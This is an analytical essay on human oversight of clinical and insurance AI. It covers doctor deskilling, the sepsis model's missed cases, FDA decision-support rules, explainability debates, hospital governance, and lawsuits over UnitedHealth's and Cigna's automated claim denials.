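A reviewer needs to be able to do the task without the machine. If doctors lose that ability through using AI, they will catch fewer of its errors the longer a hospital relies on it.

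Budzyń and colleagues (2025) reported the first direct evidence that doctors can lose skill after they start using AI. They studied colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. The study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4 per cent after.

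The fall is large enough to matter to patients, but Sánchez points out that the study had no randomised comparison and covered only short periods. The patients may have differed between the periods, or the season may have affected the results. The study also cannot distinguish a loss of skill from doctors paying less attention when the AI is off.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of examinations at first, 26.7 per cent with AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. After the researchers adjusted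 for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors performed about as well at the end as at the start, so they had neither lost skill nor learned much from the AI.

This weakens the Polish finding but does not refute it. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the confidence interval still allows for a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, close to the size of the Polish fall. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors also gained nothing measurable from AI, and doctors who do not rely on a tool may have less to lose when it is taken away.

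Nobody has yet published a comparable test for mammography. The design of the MASAI trial may have unintentionally protected its radiologists' skills. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide whether to read with or without AI, so they kept practising unaided. Radiologists at a clinic that uses AI for every scan would lose that practice. Lång and colleagues also warn that good results could lead radiologists to rely on AI too much over time.

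### Why review helped in some settings

MASAI and PRAIM differ from the less favourable experiments in several ways, and no study has varied them one at a time. Comparing the studies can therefore suggest, but not prove, what makes review effective.

Radiologists in the screening studies had the image as independent evidence, and they needed only seconds to check a place the AI had marked. A doctor who receives a written diagnosis from a language model may have to work through the whole case to check it. Sánchez suggests that this difference may be why AI helped in screening but not with complex diagnoses, and says this is untested. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues also had the images. However, they received a finished rating for the mammogram rather than just a place to look.

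The order of reading may explain part of this difference. In PRAIM, the safety net could appear only after the radiologist had reached a decision, so it could not influence the first reading. It could prompt a radiologist to look again at an apparently clear scan, but never to reconsider a suspicion. The "normal" tags were visible from the start, and Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tags may reduce false alarms through automation bias.

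In MASAI, Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the risk scores first, hoping they would be less quick to suspect cancer in low-risk scans and more alert with high-risk ones. This should improve results when the scores are right. But a cancer with a low score goes to a single reader who has been led to expect nothing, and the NHS readers did badly in that situation. The overall interval cancer rate suggests that any harm from this did not outweigh the benefits in MASAI, but it does not show how many low-scoring cancers the radiologists missed.

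Reading the image first doesn't guarantee an independent judgment either. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* studied trainee radiologists who gave their own assessment before seeing the AI's. Some then changed their rating because the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than themselves, so they may have felt surer without looking at the image again.

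AI can also free time for the cases that need it. PRAIM's radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal, 30 seconds on those with no AI classification and 99 seconds on those in the safety net, which the software had flagged as highly suspicious for cancer. These figures do not show whether the extra time improved decisions. A manager could also use the time saved to raise the quota of scans, which would leave radiologists no more time for the difficult ones.

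Feedback may have helped the Swedish radiologists improve. In the safety check, those with AI support found 20 per cent more cancers than those without it, and by the end of the trial they had found 29 per cent more. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the AI, partly because they saw test results for the women they recalled. But the difference between the early and later results is small enough to be due to chance.

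This feedback also leaves out the errors that matter most. A radiologist soon learns whether a recalled woman had cancer, but may wait two years to learn that another was wrongly cleared, or may never be told. A short run of good results can even mislead doctors, as the 10 correct suggestions did in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

Some failures become visible only when someone adds up the results for many patients. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before independent researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. Doctors had seen its alerts one at a time, but the researchers found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. In Britain, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that a trial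 run of Google's mammography system at 12 NHS sites revealed a shift in the data, and that the system's threshold needed recalibrating. Because the run did not affect patients' care, the researchers could find the problem before any radiologist relied on the scores.

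## Who answers for AI in hospitals

Epic, an American company that sells patient-record software to hospitals, makes the sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases. Suppose a woman in hospital is in the early hours of sepsis, and the model scores her below the alert threshold. The doctor on duty, who has twenty other patients, attributes her fever to a minor chest infection and starts the right treatment eight hours late, after her kidneys have failed. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4 per cent increase in mortality.

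### One missed diagnosis

The manufacturer has to design the model with care, test it, and tell buyers what it is for and where its limits lie. If the software counts as a medical device, the manufacturer must also meet the requirements of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The patient can sue the manufacturer over a defective product or inadequate warnings, but it will probably reply that the software only advised the doctor, who made the decision. Strict regulation can also weaken her claim. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route, blocks many claims under state law, though most AI devices reach the market by easier routes. The manufacturer knew how the model had performed at its test sites but may not have known how it was performing in this hospital.

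The hospital bought the model and chose the score at which staff receive an alert. The studies pooled in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* used three thresholds, so two hospitals with the same software may warn their staff about different patients. An American court can hold a hospital liable for its employees' negligence and, in many states, for its own carelessness in choosing and maintaining equipment. The hospital also had the model's scores and the patients' later diagnoses, and could have compared them.

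The doctor has to examine the patient and reach the diagnosis a competent colleague would reach in the same circumstances. The patient can sue him for negligence, and a licensing board can restrict or withdraw his licence. Of the three parties, he was the least able to know about the fault, because no alert appeared for him to question.

Doctors can face a difficult choice even when the software does raise an alert. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and harmful treatment. Overriding it means writing a justification and risking liability for a delayed cancer diagnosis if the tool was right. A doctor who thinks mainly about liability will order a biopsy. Toro-Tobon argues that this form of oversight moves responsibility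 for AI safety from developers to doctors.

In a British bank, investigators would look up which senior manager's written responsibilities covered the model. In the hospital, the technology department may have bought the software, a committee of doctors may have set the threshold, and ward managers may have decided who receives the alerts. The patient's lawyer has to work out who made each decision, whereas the name of the doctor who treated her is in her notes.

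### A fault the ward could not see

Researchers often measure such a model by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that Wong and colleagues, who ran the independent test, found an AUC of 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. The meta-analysis pooled independent studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an AUC of 0.65. Individual results ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

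If 70 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, a model that misses two-thirds of cases flags about 23 of them. If 88 per cent of its alerts are false, it also raises about 170 false alarms.

A doctor would struggle to work this out on the ward. Suppose he treats six patients with sepsis in a year and the model flags three. A model that catches a third of cases is exactly as likely to produce that result as one that catches two-thirds. He may not notice the misses, since he has no reason to think about the software when he recognises sepsis himself.

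The hospital could have run the model silently, recording its scores without showing them to staff, until it had 200 sepsis cases. If the model flagged 66 of them, the hospital could estimate that the model detects between about 27 and 40 per cent of cases. It could then refuse the product or try a different threshold without knowing how the model works. Banks do much the same when they compare a credit model's predictions with actual defaults.

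The test has to reflect how staff would use the alerts. Many researchers judge a sepsis model by the highest score it gave each patient. A high score given after the doctor had ordered antibiotics could then count as a success, even though it would not have helped anyone.

In November 2022, Epic released a second version, which trains on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays at four American health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Performance still varied considerably between institutions, and staff still received many false alarms. The study advises every hospital that uses the model to validate it locally, and notes that health systems commonly adopt such tools without doing so.

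### Software outside device regulation

The FDA can demand evidence before a product reaches any hospital, but only if the product is a medical device. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act took some decision-support software out of that category. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its final guidance from January, explains the four conditions that such software has to meet:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart traces.
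- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision and does not direct it.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the last condition by describing in plain language the inputs, the general method, the training data and the results of clinical tests. The software should also point out anything missing from the patient's data. A doctor needs enough information to judge whether the recommendation suits the patient, but doesn't have to follow every calculation.

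One of the FDA's examples is a tool that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and doctors have time to consider its suggestions. But the developer does not adequately disclose which information the tool takes from the patient's record, whether it tested the tool on separate data, or which variables most influenced a recommendation. The FDA therefore treats the tool as a device, which brings it under the agency's oversight but does not ban it.

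The FDA regulates urgent tools as devices even if the developer explains them fully. It reasons that doctors are unlikely to have time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation, and that automation bias increases under time pressure. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device, as is software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours. Software that estimates the risk of future heart problems from ordinary records may escape regulation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

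The weakness of the rule is that a tool can avoid the FDA's scrutiny because it is intended to let doctors check its recommendations, even if they rarely do. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to run usability tests, but these could show that doctors are able to review a recommendation without showing that they do so on a busy ward. The experiments in which radiologists followed wrong suggestions, with the image in front of them, are a reason to measure how often doctors check.

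Generative AI fits these categories poorly. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used it in a regulated way, although Toro-Tobon notes that primary care doctors often use general-purpose products that nobody regulates as devices. In August the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is neither policy nor draft guidance, and invited comments until 19 October.

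Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that the paper ranks risk by how much the software does and how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. At the low end, software gives information without steering the user, and at the high end it acts by itself. The FDA is considering tests modelled on a doctor's training and licensing. Developers might first test a product's medical knowledge on standard questions, then run it silently alongside real care or have clinicians judge its answers. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval if it monitored products more closely afterwards. Lenz observes that the agency has been reluctant to make this trade, although its earlier guidance allowed for it.

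A generative device may also add a fourth party to the chain of responsibility, because its manufacturer often builds it on another company's model. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA would still expect the device manufacturer to evaluate the finished product. The model's developer could voluntarily file information with the FDA, and the manufacturer could refer to that file in its application. This would help the regulator, but the manufacturer and the hospital might still know little about the underlying model. The FDA has also asked how manufacturers can detect and respond to changes in that model. Covington says formal policy could be months or years away.

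### Whether anyone needs to understand the model

The explainability standard in the proposal for finance requires a responsible manager to be able to explain an AI system's functions, limits and risks. Scholars of medicine and machine learning disagree about whether hospitals should have such a standard.

The philosopher Alex John London defends opaque systems in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Medical theories about causes have often proved wrong, so London would rather rely on careful tests of accuracy than on a plausible explanation. A hospital manager who took his view could explain a model's limits and risks from its test results, but could describe its functions only in outline.

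Epic's model supports London's emphasis on testing, but shows that testing a model elsewhere is not enough. A drug's molecule stays the same after its trial, whereas a model's accuracy can change with a software update, a new threshold or a different group of patients. London's argument therefore gives a hospital good grounds to use an opaque model only if the hospital keeps testing the model on its own patients.

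Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that developers should build models people can understand instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She finds that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful items such as age and test results. An explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because one that was always right would be equivalent to the model itself. Her approach would fully meet the standard proposed for finance, but it is harder to apply to scans, for which the most accurate models tend to be complex.

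The two versions of Epic's sepsis model provide mixed evidence on her view. The first was a penalised regression, which adds up weighted inputs and is one of the easier kinds of model to understand if the owner reveals the weights. But reading the weights would not have shown that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. The second combines many decision trees and is harder to understand. It has done better in tests, although these used different hospitals and may have defined sepsis differently. Still, knowing a model's inputs can help a hospital decide what to test. The second version's inputs include the medicines staff have given the patient, so a careful reviewer would ask whether it sometimes recognises sepsis only because doctors have already started treating it.

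In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainability in Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam criticise the explanations that software generates for individual patients. A heat map may show which area of a chest X-ray most influenced the output, but not what in that area mattered. The model may have responded to a sign of pneumonia or to an irrelevant detail in the same place, and a doctor may assume it was the sign of pneumonia. Ghassemi and her colleagues think such tools can help developers examine a model across many cases, but for decisions about individuals they put more trust in thorough validation.

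Their criticism exposes a risk in the proposal for finance. A manager could show a regulator heat maps and appear to meet the explainability standard, even if the maps had never helped a doctor catch an error. The regulator could avoid this by asking for evidence that the explanations improve decisions.

The disagreement with Rudin is partly about whether an equally accurate interpretable model exists. If one does, a hospital has little reason to choose the opaque model. If not, the hospital has to decide how many extra missed diagnoses it would accept for a model that staff can follow. The woman with sepsis would have gained more from a timely alert than from a good explanation of why none appeared. Even with an opaque model, the hospital could still give her a useful account afterwards by telling her the score, the threshold and how often the model misses such cases.

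### Asking hospitals to test for themselves

On 17 September 2025, two American bodies published guidance on how hospitals should manage AI: the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which brings together health systems and technology companies. In its announcement, the coalition presents the guidance as a basis for hospitals' internal governance (CHAI, 2025).

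In their guidance, the Joint Commission and CHAI ask hospitals to set policies for local validation and monitoring, according to 24x7's *Joint Commission CHAI Release Initial Guidance AI Healthcare*. They also ask hospitals to create formal governance teams with AI expertise, according to HAP's *5 Fast Facts* (2025). Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* lists data security and voluntary reporting of AI safety problems among the guidance's other elements. A hospital that followed this advice would have had a good chance of finding the fault in Epic's first model. But Yoo, Ratican and colleagues stress in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the guidance is not binding. The Joint Commission and CHAI also plan a voluntary certification programme.

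Small hospitals would find the guidance expensive to follow, because many of the costs don't depend on the number of patients. If a governance team cost $300,000 a year, for example, that would be $10 per admission for a hospital with 30,000 admissions a year and $150 for one with 2,000.

Even with more money, a small hospital may have too few cases to test a model reliably. If it treats 40 patients with sepsis a year and the model flags 13, the true detection rate could be from about 20 to 48 per cent. Reaching 200 cases would take five years, and Epic might have replaced the model by then. Small hospitals could pool their results, but they would have to allow for the large differences between sites that researchers found with both versions of Epic's model. A shared validation service could at least reject a model that does badly everywhere.

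The guidance gives institutions more of the work, as several critics of case review have demanded. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue in *The Lancet* (June 2026) that human-in-the-loop oversight offers more symbolic reassurance than protection. Pakenham-Walsh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, summarises their three reasons. AI can spread existing inequalities on an unprecedented scale. A single reviewer, whom the rules treat as neutral, may miss harms that fall on people with several disadvantages at once. Doctors often lack the time and institutional support to question an output. In poorer countries, where each doctor may have very many patients, assuming that someone is always available to check could even increase the risk.

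The second reason resembles a problem doctors face on the ward. If a model works badly for elderly women from one ethnic minority, a doctor may see too few of them to notice, while a hospital group could find the pattern in its records. "Symbolic" is too sweeping for breast screening, where radiologists dismissed hundreds of false alarms, but it fits the silent sepsis model much better.

Abulibdeh and colleagues want doctors to treat AI output as one input in their deliberations, communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems, and liability to move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy AI. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a less radical proposal, from a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen. They would keep clinicians' oversight but require that clinicians understand the system and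 have time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. A hospital's management controls most of these conditions, so a rule that punishes only the doctor gives management little reason to provide them.

### What a named executive would add

A senior-manager regime would also move responsibility upwards, but to a person rather than an institution. Abulibdeh and colleagues criticise current governance for placing responsibility on individuals and obscuring the institution's part in the harm. Naming an executive could repeat this mistake if the board gave that person no budget or power to refuse a purchase. An executive with both would have a personal reason to order the silent test, and the regulator would know whom to ask for the results.

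No country appears to have enacted such a regime for hospital AI. The closest plan is in England, where the UK government decided in July 2025 to create a statutory barring system for board-level directors of NHS bodies and their direct reports. A written statement in Parallel Parliament's *Regulation of NHS Managers* (2025) links the decision to earlier inquiries, including those into infected blood and events at the Countess of Chester Hospital. The plan responds to failures of patient safety and candour in general, not to AI. The Health and Care Professions Council, which already regulates paramedics and physiotherapists, would run the barring system.

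NHS Employers' *New regulation NHS managers outcome and next steps* explains that the council would keep a list of people unfit for senior posts. Unlike physiotherapists, managers would not have to meet a set standard of education and fitness to join a register. *Professional regulation still more questions than answers*, from the managers' union MiP, adds that ministers will consider including less senior managers only after a review. The law firm Mills & Reeve expected a three-month consultation on draft legislation in the second half of 2026. In Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2025), a minister promised legislation within the current Parliament.

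| | British banks (SM&CR) | Planned NHS barring system | US hospital guidance (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Named senior managers | Directors and their direct reports | A governance team |
| Regulator's approval before appointment | Yes | No, but barred people cannot take senior posts | No |
| Written statement of each person's area | Yes | Not in the announced plans | No |
| Main sanction | Fine or ban | Ban | None |

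The barring system would give NHS managers a penalty to fear, but without written statements of responsibility, an investigator would still have to find out who was in charge of the sepsis model. A fuller regime could require each hospital to name the executive who approves clinical AI, record what local testing that person relied on, and give them the power to switch a system off. If a sepsis alert were switched off, staff could fall back on one of the simple scores that many wards already use, such as the National Early Warning Score.

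The TSB case suggests how a regulator might then judge an executive who accepted Epic's published results without checking them. The executive might reply that other hospitals did the same. As in banking, that defence may succeed while poor testing remains common. The regulator could change this by requiring hospitals to run a silent test before using any diagnostic alert, provided small hospitals had access to a shared service.

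Such a regime would still not compensate the woman whose kidneys failed. She would have to bring a claim against the hospital, the doctor or the manufacturer, and she would first have to learn that a model had given her too low a score. The hospital can tell her this only if it keeps records of scores that triggered no alert.

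## Health insurers' AI-assisted claim denials

When a health insurer refuses to pay, the patient gets a letter but may not learn from it whether software played a part. In many American states, a doctor must review a claim before the insurer can deny it on medical grounds, so insurers can say that a person makes the decision. Lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Cigna concern what that person actually does.

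The harm from a wrong denial depends on its timing. If the insurer denies coverage before or during treatment, the patient has to pay for the care or go without it. If it denies coverage afterwards, the patient has had the care but may face a bill.

### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to traditional Medicare, the public insurance for Americans who are over 65 or disabled. After a serious illness or injury, these plans can cover a stay in a skilled nursing facility. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses nH Predict to help manage these stays. The software compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how long the stay will last.

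Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry. His estate leads a proposed class action that began in November 2023.

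The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) summarises the complaint as alleging that employees had to follow the tool's rigid criteria or risk dismissal. The plaintiffs say the company knew the tool was inaccurate because patients won more than 90 per cent of appeals against claim denials. They also accuse it of sending a new denial whenever a patient won, and of paying the few claims that reached a court.

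UnitedHealth rejects this. The 2025 ruling recorded that the company denied any use of nH Predict, but the company has since given a more specific account in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It says about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator cannot establish that a stay is medically necessary, one of about 122 medical directors, all licensed physicians, reviews the patient's records and decides. The company says the directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. It accepts that coordinators use the tool to plan discharges and help set the dates for reviewing a stay, although they can choose other dates.

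If this account is accurate, the software can influence when someone questions a stay, even though it does not deny claims. Suppose nH Predict estimates 14 days for one patient and 21 for another with the same injury. If the coordinator schedules reviews to match those estimates, the first patient could lose coverage a week earlier, even if the physician who decides never sees the prediction.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. He let the claims for breach of contract and of the implied duty of good faith proceed. UnitedHealth had told members in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians made the decisions, and did not mention AI, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. The surviving claims therefore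 rest on the company's own promise of human review, though an insurer could weaken future claims of this kind by rewriting its documents. At this stage the judge had to assume the allegations were true, and he did not rule on whether they are.

In March 2026, an *Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about nH Predict's design goals, the evaluation and pay of its post-acute care staff, and the work of its internal AI Review Board. The company did not have to disclose the tool's source code, data or rules. The order did not resolve whether nH Predict decides coverage. It also cited a Senate investigation's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. UnitedHealth began using both in July 2019, so the increase could have come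 from naviHealth's management as much as from its software.

As in the TSB case, investigators can learn a good deal about responsibility without understanding the technology. They can use staff records, training materials and emails to establish whether a physician made a decision. They would have to test the model to establish whether its predictions were accurate.

The case is still some way from trial. On 1 September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth amend its answer and moved the plaintiffs' deadline for naming experts to 14 October (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). The amendment concerns a "filed-rate" defence (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). Under this doctrine, courts generally cannot award damages that would effectively change a price a regulator has accepted. The docket kept by Georgetown Law shows no ruling on class certification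 as of 18 September.

### Cigna and the list of codes

Cigna's system, PxDx, checks claims after treatment. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used it to deny more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied about 60,000 in a month. A former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to submit 50 denials, according to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

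PxDx matches procedures to diagnoses. If a laboratory bills for a vitamin D test to investigate bone pain, and Cigna's list does not accept bone pain as grounds for that test, the system marks the claim for denial. A doctor can then reject it along with many others without opening the patient's file. Guts and Growth (2023), a blog that quotes ProPublica's report, calls the system a list and notes that Cigna adopted it more than a decade earlier.

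Cigna says it uses technology to verify coding, according to The Hospitalist. In public statements in 2023, the company also described PxDx as a simple sorting tool that did not use AI and automatically paid most of the claims it reviewed. It added that nobody was denied care, because the review came after treatment.

Cigna's description of the technology is consistent with the reporting. PxDx appears to be a set of simple rules, so someone with access to the list could explain every denial. It would meet a strict standard of explainability and still reject a patient whose doctor had a good but unusual reason for ordering the test. That reason would be in the patient's file, which Cigna's doctors allegedly did not open.

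Members of Cigna's plans are suing the company in California, alleging that it did not give their claims the thorough and fair review that state rules require. On 30 October 2026, they asked the court to certify a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). In April, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California had given Cigna until 23 December to respond (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). That date may have moved, because the plaintiffs filed their motion two weeks after the deadline set in the same order.

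### How a reviewer loses power without losing authority

A doctor who has to review 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, with no breaks. Cigna's doctors would have needed 100 hours in total to issue its 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each, 6,000 hours at 72 seconds each, and 25,000 hours at five minutes each. Working 25,000 hours in two months would take about 75 full-time doctors. An insurer that promises individual review therefore has to employ enough people to do it.

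Short reviews aren't always careless. The radiologists in the German screening study spent a median of 16 seconds on scans that the software had tagged as normal, but they could see the whole image. A doctor who rejects a claim without opening the file sees only the codes, so even a skilled one will correct almost none of the system's errors.

Lack of time may matter less at UnitedHealth. If each of the 1,500 coordinators who monitor continuing stays referred two cases a day, and all 122 medical directors worked on them, the directors would have about 20 minutes for each case. The more serious allegation, reported by HEALTH CARE un-covered, is that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 goal of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the days the algorithm projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

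Suppose a coordinator has 50 patients with an average projected stay of 20 days, or 1,000 days in total. If the target applies to the total, it leaves 10 days to spare. Two patients who each need five extra days use all of them, and any further extension has to be offset by a shorter stay for someone else. The coordinator can still approve every extension, but each approval now puts their job at risk. Referring the case to a medical director is safer for the coordinator but exposes the patient to a possible denial.

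Such a target would also undermine validation of nH Predict. If staff end stays to match its predictions, the tool will look accurate when those predictions are compared with actual lengths of stay, even if patients leave too early. UnitedHealth would need other evidence, such as how many patients later returned to hospital or how well they could walk.

Defaults can also weaken human review. In PxDx, as ProPublica described it, the denial was ready and the doctor only had to submit it. A doctor who disagreed would have had to open the file and deal with the claim separately. An insurer could reverse the default by paying any claim that no doctor has opened by a deadline. It would then pay for some unnecessary care, which would raise premiums, but a shortage of reviewers would cost the insurer money instead of leaving patients with bills.

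The case for named-manager accountability is strong here because a senior manager, not the coordinators or medical directors, sets the caseloads and targets. A regulator could ask who approved the 1 per cent goal and what that person had done to find out whether it harmed patients. UnitedHealth's AI Review Board resembles the committees that Buckley and colleagues proposed for finance. The documents the court ordered may show whether the board ever considered how staff used the tool.

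### What the law asks of the reviewer

Several states have responded by specifying who must make a denial and how. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity and reserves that decision for a licensed clinician. Maryland has a similar law. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually. Texas forbids automated systems from making denials, even in part.

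Federal rules for Medicare Advantage also require a clinician to review denials. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explained in 2024 that a plan may use an algorithm to predict the length of a stay but may not end coverage based on that prediction alone. The plan must assess the patient's current condition.

| | California SB 1120 | Arizona HB 2175 | Medicare Advantage rules |
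|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed clinician | Physician or other professional competent in the clinical issue | The insurer's medical director | Physician or other professional with relevant expertise |
| Individual assessment | Yes, and the tool may not rely solely on group data | Yes, for each denial | Yes, using the patient's history, notes and physician's recommendations |
| Independent judgement | The tool may not supplant clinicians' decisions | Required, and the director may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation | Not stated in those words |
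| Disclosure | Written policies must cover the tool, and regulators may inspect it | No specific duty about AI | Plans must publish their internal coverage criteria but need not tell patients about AI |

Arizona's requirement of independent judgement comes closest to addressing the problem in these cases. A doctor who submits 50 denials in 10 seconds plainly breaks it, but one who opens each file, reads for 72 seconds and agrees with the software may not, and a regulator would struggle to prove that the doctor had relied on the software. None of the three sets of rules specifies a minimum review time, limits caseloads or bans targets based on an algorithm's predictions. It is not yet clear whether the state laws have reduced wrongful denials.

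The state laws also leave out many patients. As the 2025 ruling explains, federal standards override state law for Medicare Advantage plans except on licensing and solvency, so SB 1120 would probably not have helped Lokken. Federal employee-benefits law similarly limits what states can require of employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves.

A broader dispute is whether the federal government should override state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the laws remain in force unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them. Arizona's rule may be harder to attack as an AI law because it applies whether the recommendation comes from software or a colleague.

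### Medicare's own pilot

Traditional Medicare has rarely required approval before treatment. In January 2026 CMS began a six-year pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to review approval requests for 13 kinds of treatment that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, including steroid injections for back pain. Doctors can skip the request, but the same companies may then review the claim before Medicare pays it.

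Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model* reports that CMS promised clinicians would validate the technology's decisions. HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry* (2026) reports that the companies receive a percentage of the savings from denied claims, although CMS says it will penalise them for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates. A clinician who works for such a company may therefore reduce its income by overruling a denial. The penalty for high appeal rates could encourage better decisions, but it also gives the company a reason to make appeals difficult.

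Cohere Health, which handles requests in Texas, says that its technology only automates approvals and never denies care. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, officials there estimated that 62 per cent of requests were approved at the first attempt. Even if the AI only approves requests, it still determines which ones could be denied, and a clinician may treat its failure to approve as a warning. The remaining 38 per cent were not necessarily wrongful denials, since doctors may have sent incomplete records.

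Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first study of the pilot's effects, a research letter, in *JAMA* in October 2026. They compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that in the first six months, relative to the other states, steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent and the other affected services by 19.5 per cent. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* adds that services outside the pilot did not change significantly, which strengthens the case that the approval requirement caused the fall.

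Neprash said the researchers could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The study measures the combined effect of the approval requirement and the AI, so reviewers without AI might have produced the same reduction. Some of the missing treatments may only have been delayed. Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma, travelled to his clinic in February for a back injection and learned that he needed approval, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*. He received it about a month later. An injection delayed from June to July would count as a reduction in the first six months.

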